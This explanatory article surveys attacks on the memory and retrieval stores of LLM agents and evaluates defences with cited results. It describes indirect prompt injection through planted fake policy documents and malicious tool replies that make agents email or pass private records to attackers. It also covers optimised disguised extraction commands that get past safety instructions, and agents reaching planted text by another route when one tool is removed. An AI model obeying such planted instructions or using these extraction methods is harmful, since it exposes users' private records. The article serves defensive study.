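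A daily limit also delays a patient attacker without stopping them. Given up to 5,000 queries, RAGCrawler reached 90% of the documents in three of the stores that Yao and colleagues tested. None of the older attacks reached that level on any store. At 20 queries a day, one account would need about eight months to send 5,000 queries, which might be long enough for an operator to notice. Replacing the daily limit with a lifetime limit would eventually lock out every regular user.

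Blocked queries should count towards the limit. *SNAPRAG* (2026) tested its attack and two others on RAG systems with a safety classifier, counting each refused query against the attacker's limit. The defence made attacks less efficient and reduced extraction in some settings, but didn't reliably stop attackers from recovering the store. Honest users also lose queries under this rule when the classifier wrongly refuses them.

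Membership inference needs far fewer queries than extraction. The Interrogation Attack uses about 30 queries per document, and *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes an attack that needs about five. An intruder checking whether one patient's note is in the store could stay within any query limit that a working doctor would tolerate.

An operator could also limit the number of records instead of queries. For example, each month the agent could show the model at most 40 different records belonging to other people on behalf of any one user, then search only the records it has already used for that user. The limit would be 40 per account, however many queries the user sends and whatever the value of k. A doctor who asks similar questions every day would keep retrieving the same few examples and might never reach the limit. A user with more varied work would reach it sooner, and the agent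 would then have to rely on older, less suitable examples.

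## Attacks that do not come through the user's query

A limit on each user's queries can only stop attackers who are users. An agent also reads web pages, documents, emails and tool outputs, and an attacker who can put text into any of these can attack the agent without an account. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

In the notation of the memory cycle, the model's input gains another part, d, for the outside text that the agent fetches during a task:

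LLM(C || E(g(q), M) || g(q) || d) = s

A defence on the query changes only q. If a doctor asks the agent to summarise a new guideline, her query is harmless, so even a perfect filter should accept it. Any hostile instruction in the guideline reaches the model through d.

Memory prolongs the problem, because the agent may store part of d and retrieve it weeks later as one of its own records. Poisoning through user queries, as in MINJA, has the same result. In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) point out that a filter on tool replies can miss the stored text when the agent retrieves it, because it now arrives as a memory. Memories usually go in the system prompt, which models are trained to give more weight.

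### The Minimiser and the Sanitiser

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested six defences against an attack of this kind. The agent had a memory, an email tool and a store of three documents. One was a confidential project document. The attacker had planted the other two, which were fake company rules that directed email to an outside address.

Each attack run had four sessions. In the first, the user asked the agent to find the compliance rules and save them. Two ordinary sessions followed, and in the fourth the user asked for a draft of a project status email. The system cleared the conversation between sessions but kept the memory and the documents. In every successful run, the agent sent an email to the attacker's address.

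Leong ran each of nine open models 40 times under each of six defences and 40 times with no defence, then repeated all of these runs without an attack, for a total of 5,040 runs.

The Minimiser removes irrelevant parts of the user's query, which it identifies by the words they contain. The Sanitiser checks the query with pattern rules and a small classifier built from 60 examples. Neither defence changed anything in the 360 sessions in which the agent stored the instruction, because the user's request contained nothing hostile. The table shows the percentage of attack runs that succeeded.

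| Defence | Where it acts | All nine models | Seven models with reproducible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.6 | 99.6 |
| Minimiser | User's query | 88.9 | 100 |
| Sanitiser | User's query | 88.9 | 100 |
| Sanitiser's classifier | Retrieved documents | 88.9 | 100 |
| Small language model as judge | Retrieved documents | 88.9 | 100 |
| Security rules | System prompt | 77.8 | 100 |
| No recall tool (Memory Sandbox) | Agent's tools | 11.1 | 0 |

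The gap between 88.6% and 88.9% comes from one undefended run that timed out before the agent sent anything. Almost every model leaked either in all 40 runs of a test or in none, so the percentages in the third column are effectively counts of models. 88.9% means eight of the nine models leaked, and 11.1% means one did. Leong also chose models on which the attack had already worked, and six of the nine belong to the Qwen family. The results are good evidence of how a defence can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail across models.

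The Minimiser and the Sanitiser would have failed even with a better classifier, because the hostile text was never in the query. Running the classifier on the documents, where the hostile text was, still removed none of them. The attack document used formal regulatory language and looked like a real policy, and judges with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters both missed it every time.

Three much stronger models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each flagged the attack document in all 50 trials and flagged none of the harmless documents. This is promising, but every trial used the same attack document. Leong also tested only ten harmless documents and didn't run these judges inside an agent.

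One security rule barred the agent from sending email to any address the user hadn't provided in the current session. The rules appeared to help only one model, whose undefended result later failed to reproduce. In a separate test, a direct instruction not to act on email rules from memory stopped GPT-5.1 from doing so in all 50 runs and GPT-4.1-mini in none.

### Removing the recall tool

Memory Sandbox removes the tool that reads saved items. The agent can still save items and list their names, but not open them. This stopped the attack completely on eight of the nine models.

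The ninth, QwQ-32B, did worse with the defence than without it. With its recall tool, it put the attacker's address in a draft but declined to send the email. Without the tool, it searched the document store again, found the original instruction and sent the email in all 40 runs. Leong couldn't reproduce this reversal after restarting the machine, so it doesn't establish that the defence harms this model.

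However, other models took the same route. With the recall tool removed, Mistral Large 3 leaked in 39 of 40 runs, gpt-oss-120b in 22 and GLM-5 in 13. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.1 leaked in 74 of 99 runs. When Leong also removed document search, neither GPT-5.1 nor GPT-4.1-mini leaked in 905 runs combined. Blocking one path to the hostile text may achieve little if the agent has another.

Leong didn't measure how removing recall affects normal performance, because the runs without an attack needed nothing from memory. Removing it would effectively leave an agent like EHRAgent with no memory. A milder alternative keeps the recall tool but deletes from the recalled text any email address that the user hasn't mentioned. This reduced attack success from 100% to 0% on three models, though an attacker could disguise the address to evade the filter.

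Commercial models are also vulnerable. Leong tested 29 of them without defences, and 18 leaked at least once. Three others stored the attacker's address and never leaked in 40 runs, but they sent almost no email because the user had asked only for a draft. When the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send it, GPT-5.4 leaked in 20 of 20 runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in six and GPT-5.6-sol in five. Tests of a defence therefore need to include tasks that require the agent to act.

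### Extraction through a tool

Leong's attacker wanted a project document, whereas SPORE, an attack presented by Gao and colleagues, targets the memory itself. (An unrelated 2026 paper uses the same name.) The attacker runs an outside service that the victim's agent calls, such as a weather tool. Keeping users' memories separate doesn't help, because the agent is working for the records' owner and can retrieve them.

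The agents in this study search memory with each tool reply as well as with the user's query. A malicious reply can therefore both steer the search and command the agent to pass the retrieved records back to the tool in its next call. The SPORE attack sends the command first and leaves it in the conversation, so later replies only have to steer the search. Sending the two parts separately keeps a long command from narrowing the search.

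Gao and colleagues tested an agent running on GPT-5-mini with a memory of 200 medical records. The agent called the malicious tool in response to 200 user queries. The table shows the percentage of records each attack extracted. The other three are earlier attacks adapted to work through a tool.

| Attack | No defence | Filtering tool replies | Security rules in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
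| MEXTRA | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| IKEA | 12.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| RAG-Thief | 30.0 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| SPORE | 80.0 | 54.0 | 32.5 |

The filter was a language model that looked for hostile instructions in each reply and neutralised them. It cut RAG-Thief's extraction by two thirds but SPORE's by only one third, leaving 108 of the 200 records exposed. Gao and colleagues attribute SPORE's smaller reduction to the automatic search that optimised its wording with a method designed to get past safety rules written in ordinary language. SPORE's later replies also contain no command, so the filter probably had little to detect. The comparison doesn't show how often either defence disrupted legitimate tools.

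They recommend sorting records by sensitivity and giving each tool access only to the ones it needs. A weather service might receive a city but no medical history. The platform would enforce these limits outside the model, so no wording in a tool's reply could override them. They didn't test the idea, and it would be hard to apply to a record that mentions a city and a diagnosis in the same sentence.

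### What the defences cost an agent

Piet and colleagues used a simulated email assistant to measure both how well defences protect an agent and how much capability it loses. The attacker sends one email, and part of it enters the agent's memory when the user asks the agent to read the inbox. That part stays inactive until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as health or tax, and then makes the agent email the user's message to the attacker.

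The attack was adaptive. For each defence and type of memory, a program wrote many versions of the email, tested them and developed the most successful ones. In these tests, the assistant completed 100 ordinary sessions after receiving the email and before the sensitive subject came up. The table shows percentages for Gemini 3.1 Pro with two types of memory: a RAG-style store of past conversations, and Mem0, which stores short facts.

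| Defence | RAG: attacks that succeeded | RAG: tasks completed | Mem0: attacks that succeeded | Mem0: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 99 | 80 | 94 |
| Store only the user's messages | 5 | 89 | 10 | 76 |
| Store nothing from sessions that read email | 5 | 71 | 5 | 66 |
| Limit entries to 80 characters | 30 | 89 | 20 | 79 |
| Block sending after contact with untrusted text | 0 | 71 | 0 | 65 |

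There were 20 test cases, four for each of five subjects, so the difference between 0% and 5% is a single case. The 80-character limit was the weakest defence, because the program could find shorter attacks. On a third type of memory, a plain list of facts about the user, the limit left attack success at 85% and reduced the share of tasks completed from 74% to 59%.

The task scores are averages over seven types of task, which can hide a complete failure. Storing nothing from email sessions and blocking sending both give 71% on the RAG store, and each reduces two task types to zero. If the other five work almost perfectly, the average is

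5 / 7 = 71%

The first defence prevents the assistant from recalling anything from a session in which it read email. The second prevents it from completing the two types of task that end in sending an email. An operator whose users never send email through the agent could adopt the second and lose little, but it would be useless for a customer-service agent.

Storing only the user's messages, which looks like the best compromise in the table, removes the agent's own answers from memory. On the RAG store, success at tasks that depend on earlier answers fell from 95% to 25%. The loss would be worse for EHRAgent, because the useful half of each record is the solution the agent wrote.

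Blocking is the only one of the four that has a proof. When a session reads the inbox, the system marks that session and anything stored from it as untrusted. If a new session retrieves a marked memory, it becomes untrusted too, and the system then refuses to send email. The attack works only if its stored text is retrieved, and that retrieval triggers the block.

### How summaries hide the source

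Summarising records can reduce the private text that leaks, but it can also make planted text look more trustworthy. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that recommends a numbered workflow for setting up monitors. The agent's summary keeps the recommendation but records it as the user's own workflow, omitting that it came from a stranger's website.

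The test used 30 synthetic hostile cases, with summaries written by Qwen2.5-14B. The agent later carried out the attacker's action in 28 of them. With the original text in memory, all 30 attacks succeeded, so summarising removed very little of the danger.

A filter that looked for typical injection phrases made no difference because the summaries no longer contained them. A content filter that looked for payment terms, web addresses and other risky text reduced attack success to 0.200 but blocked half of the legitimate actions. On 726 cases adapted from recorded agent runs, the content filter reduced attack success from 1.000 to 0.518 and blocked 22.7% of legitimate actions.

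Memory can be unsafe even when few attacks succeed. In one test where a smaller model wrote the summaries, only 8.3% of attacks succeeded, but 99% of the summaries presented the outside text as user history or an approved workflow. Another agent using the same memory might act on those summaries.

A memory's source is also hard to recover afterwards. Xu and colleagues had a checker infer the source of each memory from its wording. A strict version of the checker refused every legitimate action, and a lenient version let 98.4% of attacks through.

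### Keeping a record of origin

The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall stores a text's origin separately from its summary, in fields that the summarising model can't edit. It assigns these fields according to where the text arrived. The trust levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, confirmed by the user, and system.

A summary may combine several sources, so each claim in it gets no more authority than its least trusted source:

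authority(claim) ≤ min { authority(o) : o is a source of the claim }

Only a recorded event, such as the user pressing a confirmation button for that action, can raise the level. A web page containing the text "the user has confirmed this" stays external.

Before the agent acts, the system finds the memories that mention the same account, file or address as the proposed action. If the match is unclear, the system uses the least trusted of the possible memories. Reading requires at least external authority, and opening a saved workflow requires user history. Sending, buying, deleting or changing a password requires confirmation. The monitor workflow could still help the agent find information, but it couldn't justify a purchase.

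Checking the action is essential. When Xu and colleagues had the summaries mention their sources but left out the check, the attack success rate on one set of synthetic cases was 0.967, compared with 0.867 for ordinary summaries.

With correct labels, the full system allowed no unauthorised high-risk action and, in the main tests, blocked no legitimate one. Much of this result follows from the design, because the legitimate cases already included the confirmations that the system requires. The tests with faulty labels are more informative. When 20% of the origin labels were missing, no attack succeeded, but the success rate for legitimate cases fell to 81.4%. Forging 10% of confirmations let 8.8% of attacks through, and understating the risk of 10% of actions let 11.2% through.

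Origin tracking also protects actions better than it protects secrets. The policy classes a search as reading, and it allows external text to prompt reading, so a malicious search tool could still receive private records in the agent's request. To stop an attack like SPORE, an operator would have to treat as high-risk any call that sends memory contents to an outside tool.

### Which defences can move to other inputs

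Filters can also check documents, emails and tool replies if the filtering model is strong enough. This takes more computation because one query may bring in many documents, each needing its own check. An instruction in a weather report is suspicious in itself, unlike one from a user, who is supposed to instruct the agent. Company policies are harder to judge because they legitimately tell people what to do.

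Removing irrelevant passages would not have stopped Leong's attack even if the Minimiser had worked on documents, because the user had asked for compliance rules and the attack document looked like a compliance rule. A faithful paraphrase would preserve the false rule, just as it preserves a command in a query. If an operator paraphrases or summarises outside text, the system should first record where the text came from.

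Random character changes transfer badly. As with queries, they would corrupt exact details but probably leave a plain-English instruction readable.

Retrieval limits work better, at least when a tool's reply triggers the memory search. In Gao and colleagues' tests, reducing k from 6 to 2 lowered SPORE's extraction from 90.5% to about 60%. Limits on each user's queries don't directly apply to this attack, because the user is the victim. SPORE extracted 47% of the memory when the user called the malicious tool only 20 times, because the planted command kept working during the user's other questions.

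An operator could instead limit how many different records each tool may receive. Decoy records might also help if the system tracked which tool received them rather than which user retrieved them. None of these studies tested either idea, and both require the platform to inspect what the agent sends to its tools.

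## Comparing and combining the defences

The studies of these defences used different attacks, models and stores, so an operator can't rank the defences by their published percentages. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* comes closest to a like-for-like comparison, since it ran six extraction attacks against the same four defences on the same four RAG stores.

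### Six attacks against four defences

The stores held medical conversations, company emails, Harry Potter text and facts about Pokémon. The six attacks were the same as in the threshold test. Three relied on random tokens, sentences or targets, and the others were DGEA, CopyBreak and IKEA. All except IKEA used the same command, so any differences among those five come from the information part.

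| Defence | What it does | Effect on the five attacks with a command | Effect on IKEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query Block | A language model judges each query's intent before the search and refuses hostile ones | Blocked most queries | None |
| Threshold | The search drops records that aren't similar enough to the query | Reduced retrieval for four attacks, but much less for CopyBreak | Small |
| System Block | The system prompt forbids revealing private text from the records | Reduced copying and successful queries in most settings | Small |
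| Summary | The answering model must summarise the records and include only what the query needs | Reduced copying | Reduced copying, which was already low |

IKEA got past most of these defences because its natural questions contain no command and resemble the stored text. The questions also don't ask for exact wording, so the rule in the system prompt rarely applies.

The benchmark also counts successful queries, which are those where the search returns a stored record and the system gives an informative answer. Most questions from honest users would also meet that definition, so IKEA's high success rate partly shows that the system was working as intended.

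The benchmark's figures don't clearly support its description of the threshold as the strongest protection. For four attacks, the threshold roughly halved the share of retrieved records that were distinct, whereas Query Block stopped most queries from five attacks. The main comparison also covers only the attacks, so it doesn't show how many honest queries each defence would have spoiled.

The store's embedding model and the way it divides text can both affect extraction. DGEA worked well only when the attacker used the same embedding model as the store, so an operator can weaken it by keeping the model secret. IKEA and CopyBreak, which write natural language, did about equally well without this knowledge. Splitting documents into fixed-length pieces reduced extraction, while turning them into short statements of fact increased the share of sensitive information extracted per token. Chat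 memories that keep only key facts may have the same weakness.

### Reaching records and copying them

The benchmark scores retrieval and generation separately. The retrieval score is the share of distinct records among all those retrieved, and the second score measures copying:

copying score = total similarity between answers and retrieved records / all records retrieved

It calculates two similarity scores, one from shared wording and one from shared meaning. A test on Vietnamese medical questions and answers, which used the wording score, shows why both are needed. The table gives percentages.

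| Attack | Retrieval: no defence | Retrieval: Threshold | Retrieval: Summary | Copying: no defence | Copying: Threshold | Copying: Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 100 | 99.99 | 4.17 |
| DGEA | 39.5 | 19.5 | 41.0 | 98.99 | 100 | 12.88 |
| IKEA | 24.17 | 22.17 | 23.5 | 1.98 | 1.64 | 0.11 |

Without a defence, random tokens made the model copy everything it retrieved, but the search kept returning the same few records. The Summary defence reduced that copying from 100 to 4.17 without changing which records the search found, probably because random tokens relate to nothing in the store and so left nothing relevant to summarise. Summary was less effective on Chinese medical dialogues, where copying under the same attack fell from 60.71 to 36.08.

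IKEA's copying score was low even without a defence, but a score based on shared wording doesn't measure how much an attacker learned from the answers.

The two scores also suggest how well combining defences might work. For DGEA, multiplying them shows roughly how many different records the attack copied per 100 retrieved.

No defence: 0.395 × 0.99 = 39%

Threshold only: 0.195 × 1.00 = 20%

Summary only: 0.410 × 0.129 = 5%

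Both, if they act independently: 0.195 × 0.129 = 2.5%

The last figure is probably too optimistic. The records that pass a similarity threshold are the most relevant to the query, so a summary will keep more of them. The benchmark tested each defence alone and leaves coordinating them to future work.

### Attacks that search for a way past the defence

An attacker whose query is refused can reword it and try again. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* automates this in an attack called SECRET. Each extraction query has a command part and an information part. The command part combines an instruction to repeat the records with a disguise that gets the instruction past the model's safeguards. The information part triggers retrieval.

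SECRET first prepares the disguised command. One language model proposes several versions, the target system responds to each, and another model scores the responses. The best version is added to a history that guides the next round. In tests, the search took fewer than 16 queries to the target on average, few enough for a user to send in an afternoon. Commands prepared against Claude 3.7 Sonnet also worked on the other three models, so an attacker could run the search on a private copy.

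The attack then keeps the command fixed and varies the trigger. It starts with random text and, after finding a new record, looks for similar ones. When it finds no more new records nearby, it returns to random text.

The attacks targeted RAG stores of 1,000 records, with ten records retrieved per query. The defence was an instruction in the system prompt not to disclose the stored text. The table shows the percentage of the medical store's records extracted with up to about 300 queries, without and with the instruction. GCG Leak adapts the gibberish-string jailbreak to extraction.

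| Attack | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 7.6 → 0 | 23.5 → 1.0 | 23.1 → 0 | 23.6 → 8.0 |
| DGEA | 0 → 0 | 15.2 → 16.4 | 14.7 → 0 | 16.1 → 8.2 |
| GCG Leak | 6.0 → 0 | 27.3 → 0 | 27.0 → 0 | 29.5 → 10.3 |
| SECRET | 36.5 → 34.0 | 49.1 → 48.1 | 48.3 → 45.7 | 48.7 → 49.4 |

The instruction stopped most of the older attacks but barely affected SECRET. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with MARAGE, so a protective instruction that stops handwritten commands may still fail against optimised ones. All four models are now old, and newer ones may resist better.

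Without the instruction, Claude's refusal rates on earlier attacks are between 0% and 45% in the study's table. The study's text says Claude refuses nearly all of these attacks even without the instruction, but that is true only of the defended version.

*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* groups defences by whether they act on retrieval, the model's input or its output. It tested a maximum retrieval distance of 0.85, which excluded about half of the relevant documents. With this limit, the SECRET attack still extracted 24.6% of the store within about 100 queries, compared with 25.5% to 30.4% without it, depending on the model. The limit would therefore have deprived honest users of a lot of useful text while providing very little protection.

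The study also mixed public encyclopaedia text into the private store, so that attack queries would retrieve harmless documents. This had only a limited effect, even with equal numbers of private and public documents. MemPot also adds records to the store, but uses them as decoys to help identify the attacker.

Reducing the retrieval depth, k, slowed the attack, and would help most alongside a limit on queries. SECRET extracted about 30% each time when k was varied from 5 to 20, but the study allowed more queries when k was smaller. It used the minimum number that could retrieve every record, which for 1,000 records is 200 queries at k = 5 and 50 at k = 20.

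In an experiment with GPT-4o mini, SECRET extracted nothing when it used a plain command and random triggers. With an optimised command, it extracted 32.5% of the store, and the best search strategy raised this to 54.2%. Blocking the command would therefore help more than weakening the search, but SECRET optimises the command automatically.

For agent memory, Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ADAM*, describe an attack that estimates what kinds of data the memory holds and uses entropy to choose its queries. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a probability distribution:

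H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If four kinds of record are equally likely, H is 2 bits. If one kind is certain, H is 0 and the attacker would learn little from another query about it. An attacker can use H to concentrate on the parts of the memory that remain uncertain.

Lyu and colleagues report attack success rates of up to 100%. Two pages on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, compare ADAM with earlier attacks. *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on EhrAgent (test)* covers the health-records agent, and *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on ReAct (test)* covers an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. "Pirate" presumably refers to the Pirates of the RAG attack.

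| Agent and model | ADAM | Pirate | MEXTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, ChatGPT-4 | 80 | 58 | 55 |
| EHRAgent, Qwen2-72B | 82 | 54 | 54 |
| ReAct, ChatGPT-4 | 81 | 48 | 39 |
| ReAct, Qwen2-72B | 75 | 50 | 40 |

Wizwand labels this score "Equality" and a second one "Extraction Error", yet the strongest attack has the highest "Extraction Error". The labels look unreliable, so the ranking is better evidence than the exact values. ADAM ranked first on all four models listed for each agent, 25 to 42 points ahead of MEXTRA.

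ADAM adapts to each answer, so it should retrieve the same records less often than MEXTRA. A defence that works against MEXTRA may therefore do worse against ADAM.

### Why RAG results may not carry over

The benchmark and SECRET both attacked RAG stores, where the search usually receives the user's own words. In some agents, the model first decides whether to search and then writes the search query itself. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an attack on such an agent can go wrong when the model chooses a tool or when it writes the tool's input. The model in effect rewrites the attacker's query, which could drop the information part or make it clearer.

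Filters may also be less effective for agent memory than for RAG stores. Query Block stopped most commands on the RAG stores, but the language-model detector in the MemPot study missed most MEXTRA attacks on agent memory.

### When combining defences helps

Suppose one defence lets through 20% of attacks and another lets through 30%. The share that passes both is

P(passes both) = P(passes the first) × P(passes the second, given that it passed the first)

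If one defence lets through 20% of attacks and a second lets through 30%, the two together let through 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%, provided they fail independently. If every attack that passes the first also passes the second, the combined rate is 20% and the second defence adds nothing. The rate could also be lower than 6% if the second defence is especially good at catching attacks that the first misses. For example, a MEXTRA prompt with a topical phrase may pass a similarity threshold but still contain a command that a filter can catch.

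Real attacks probably fall between these cases. Suppose 15% of attacks are natural questions that pass everything, and the defences act independently on the rest. To let through 20% overall, the first defence must pass about 6% of the other attacks. The second must pass about 18% of them. Together they let through

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.06 × 0.18 ≈ 16%

Adding a third or fourth defence of the same kind would never bring this below 15%. IKEA is a real example, since three input defences together hardly changed its efficiency. An operator should therefore combine defences that depend on different properties of an attack. A filter checks for a command, a limit on distinct records works even without one, and masking reduces what a successful attack can reveal.

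The number of attempts matters as well. If each of 30 prompts has an independent 6% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.94³⁰ = 84%

If each prompt has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one leak is over 99%. Combining the defences reduces the expected number of successful prompts from six to about two, but reduces the chance of any leak much less.

Meanwhile, the costs to honest users add up. If one filter wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate queries and another refuses 3%, together they refuse

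1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 4.9%

if their mistakes are independent. If both tend to refuse the same unusual queries, the total is closer to 3%, but the same people bear most of it.

Delays add up in a similar way. A system with an intent filter, query rewriting and summaries of four retrieved records makes six extra model calls. If each call takes a second and the system summarises the records in parallel, the user waits three seconds longer. Running the filter and the rewriting model at the same time would save one of those seconds, but the system would sometimes rewrite a query that it then refuses.

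The benchmark reports the time and tokens each attack needs for 200 queries, but gives no equivalent figures for its four main defences. Operators will usually have to measure the overhead of a combination of defences themselves.

The order of the defences also matters. An intent filter should inspect the original query, because rewriting may remove evidence of the intent. If rewriting comes before a similarity threshold, the rewritten query may pass where the original would have failed. Rewriting can also change which decoys a query retrieves, so a decoy detector trained on original queries may need retraining.

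### The defences side by side

The utility figures below come from different tests and aren't directly comparable. The attacker in the table is a user who sends queries, except in rows about poisoning or tools.

| Defence | Acts on | Mainly stops | What still passes | Extra model calls | Effect on utility | Tested on agent memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting | Query | Exact-wording attacks; some commands | Natural questions; faithfully paraphrased commands | 1 per query | Sometimes changes meaning or exact strings | No |
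| Typed placeholders | Query and stored text | Exposure of recognised personal details | Missed details; other private facts | 1 small-model call per message | At most 1.6 points lower accuracy with the best detector | Utility only |
| Intent filter | Query | Obvious commands | IKEA; most MEXTRA attacks | 0 or 1 per query | Wrongly flagged 0–68% of normal queries in one study | Yes |
| Protective instruction | System prompt | Handwritten commands | Optimised commands; natural questions | 0 | Rarely measured alone | Yes, for attacks through a tool |
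| Decoy records | Memory | Repeated suspicious searches | Attacks spread over many accounts | 0 after set-up | Shopping success fell from 44.6% to 43.8% | Yes |
| Summary after retrieval | Records | Copying of irrelevant text | Facts the query asks for | Up to k per query | Removed about 90% of retrieval's benefit in one test | No |
| Summary at storage | Records | Leakage of details the summary omits | Diagnoses and other memorable facts | 1 or more per session | Recall fell by about 5 to 15 points | Yes, on single-user memories |
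| Rewriting the whole store (SAGE) | Records | Copying of original text | Meaning that remains in the rewrite | Several per document | Little change in limited tests | No |
| Random character changes | Query | Fragile gibberish strings | Commands in plain English | One fewer than the number of copies | About 6 points lower accuracy with 5% noise | No |
| Shuffling | Order of records | Little | Nearly everything | 0 | Little effect on short factual answers | No |
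| Length cap | Query | Some long commands | Short commands | 0 | Cuts off or rejects long requests | Not against extraction |
| Minimiser | Query | Irrelevant commands, if it recognises them | Commands disguised as part of the task | 0 | May remove exceptions and context | Only for attacks through documents |
| Smaller k | Search | Bulk extraction | The best match for a targeted query | 0 | Fewer worked examples | Yes |
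| Similarity threshold | Search | Random and jumbled queries | Natural and topical queries | 0 | Removed 11% of retrieval's benefit at one setting | No |
| Limit on queries | User account | Fast, large attacks | Membership inference; multiple accounts | 0 | Restricts busy users | Only by varying the number of prompts |

A smaller k, a threshold and query limits are easy to try first, and they reduce how many records an attacker can reach. Placeholders and summaries reduce how much each record reveals. The right balance depends on what the agent needs from its memory.

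### A clinical-records agent

A hospital agent that worked like EHRAgent and shared its memory among doctors would need exact patient numbers and doses, because a wrong digit could harm someone. It would get those values from the doctor's new query and the hospital database. It would need only the method from memory, which is the least privacy-sensitive part.

The hospital should first restrict each memory to the people who have reason to share it, such as the doctors in one department. Before storing each record, it could then replace the old query with a general description and the patient's details in the program with typed placeholders. To check that the program still works, the system could fill the placeholders with an invented patient's details and run the program on a test database.

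If the preparation model overlooks a private detail in 5% of records, and the agent may show each doctor at most 40 records from other doctors per month, a malicious doctor could expect to see

0.05 × 40 = 2

records with private details in a month, compared with the 50 complete queries that MEXTRA extracted. The hospital would need to measure the 5%, but the calculation shows how two imperfect defences can work together without judging anyone's intent.

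The doctor's new query should reach the agent unchanged, because rewriting it or randomly changing characters could corrupt a dose or a patient number. The hospital could still use an intent filter, as long as the filter passes flagged queries to the agent without any retrieved records instead of refusing them. After a false alarm, the agent would lack the worked examples from memory but could still attempt the task with its fixed examples.

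If tests show that two examples work as well as four, the hospital can set k = 2 and halve the number of records each query can expose. EHRAgent measures similarity by edit distance, so a threshold should allow for query length. Otherwise, it will exclude long but useful examples.

A different clinical agent might answer questions such as "What dose did we agree for this patient last week?" The exact dose is in the memory, and the agent couldn't answer if a summary removed it. The system should search only records that the doctor has permission to read, and pass on the relevant one unaltered. No input-side defence can hide the dose from an intruder using that doctor's account while still giving it to the doctor.

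### A shopping assistant

A shopping assistant can work with less precise memories. Wang and colleagues describe a web agent that solves a shopping task through a series of actions ending in a click on "Buy Now". To help with a later purchase, the agent's memory needs to preserve the useful steps but not who bought what.

The shop should keep a separate memory for each shopper's sizes, addresses and preferences, and a shared memory that holds only purchase routes. For example, the shared memory could store a request for a "navy raincoat for my son Theo, age 9, delivered to his school" as "Find children's outdoor clothing by size and colour". The stored steps would be to search for the garment, filter by size, open a result, select the colour and check the price before buying. A new shopper's query supplies the size, colour and price limit.

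Targeted queries can't steer summaries written at storage, and writing them then can also take far fewer model calls than summarising after each search. If an agent handles 100,000 requests a day and retrieves three records for each (k = 3), summarising after retrieval would need up to 300,000 extra model calls a day. If the agent completes 45% of its tasks and stores only those, summarising at storage would need about 45,000.

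If tests show that the summaries leave out necessary clicks, the shop can keep the action sequence exact and summarise only the request.

Query limits and decoy detection protect a shop less than they protect a hospital, because anyone may be able to open several accounts with the shop and split the queries among them. The shop therefore has to rely mainly on keeping personal details out of the shared memory.

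A shopping assistant can change the query more freely, because the shopper can correct a misunderstood request before paying. A rewriting model could remove irrelevant instructions, as long as it copies sizes, prices and product codes exactly. The assistant should show the item, price and delivery address and wait for confirmation before placing the order, which would also let the shopper catch a purchase prompted by a poisoned record.
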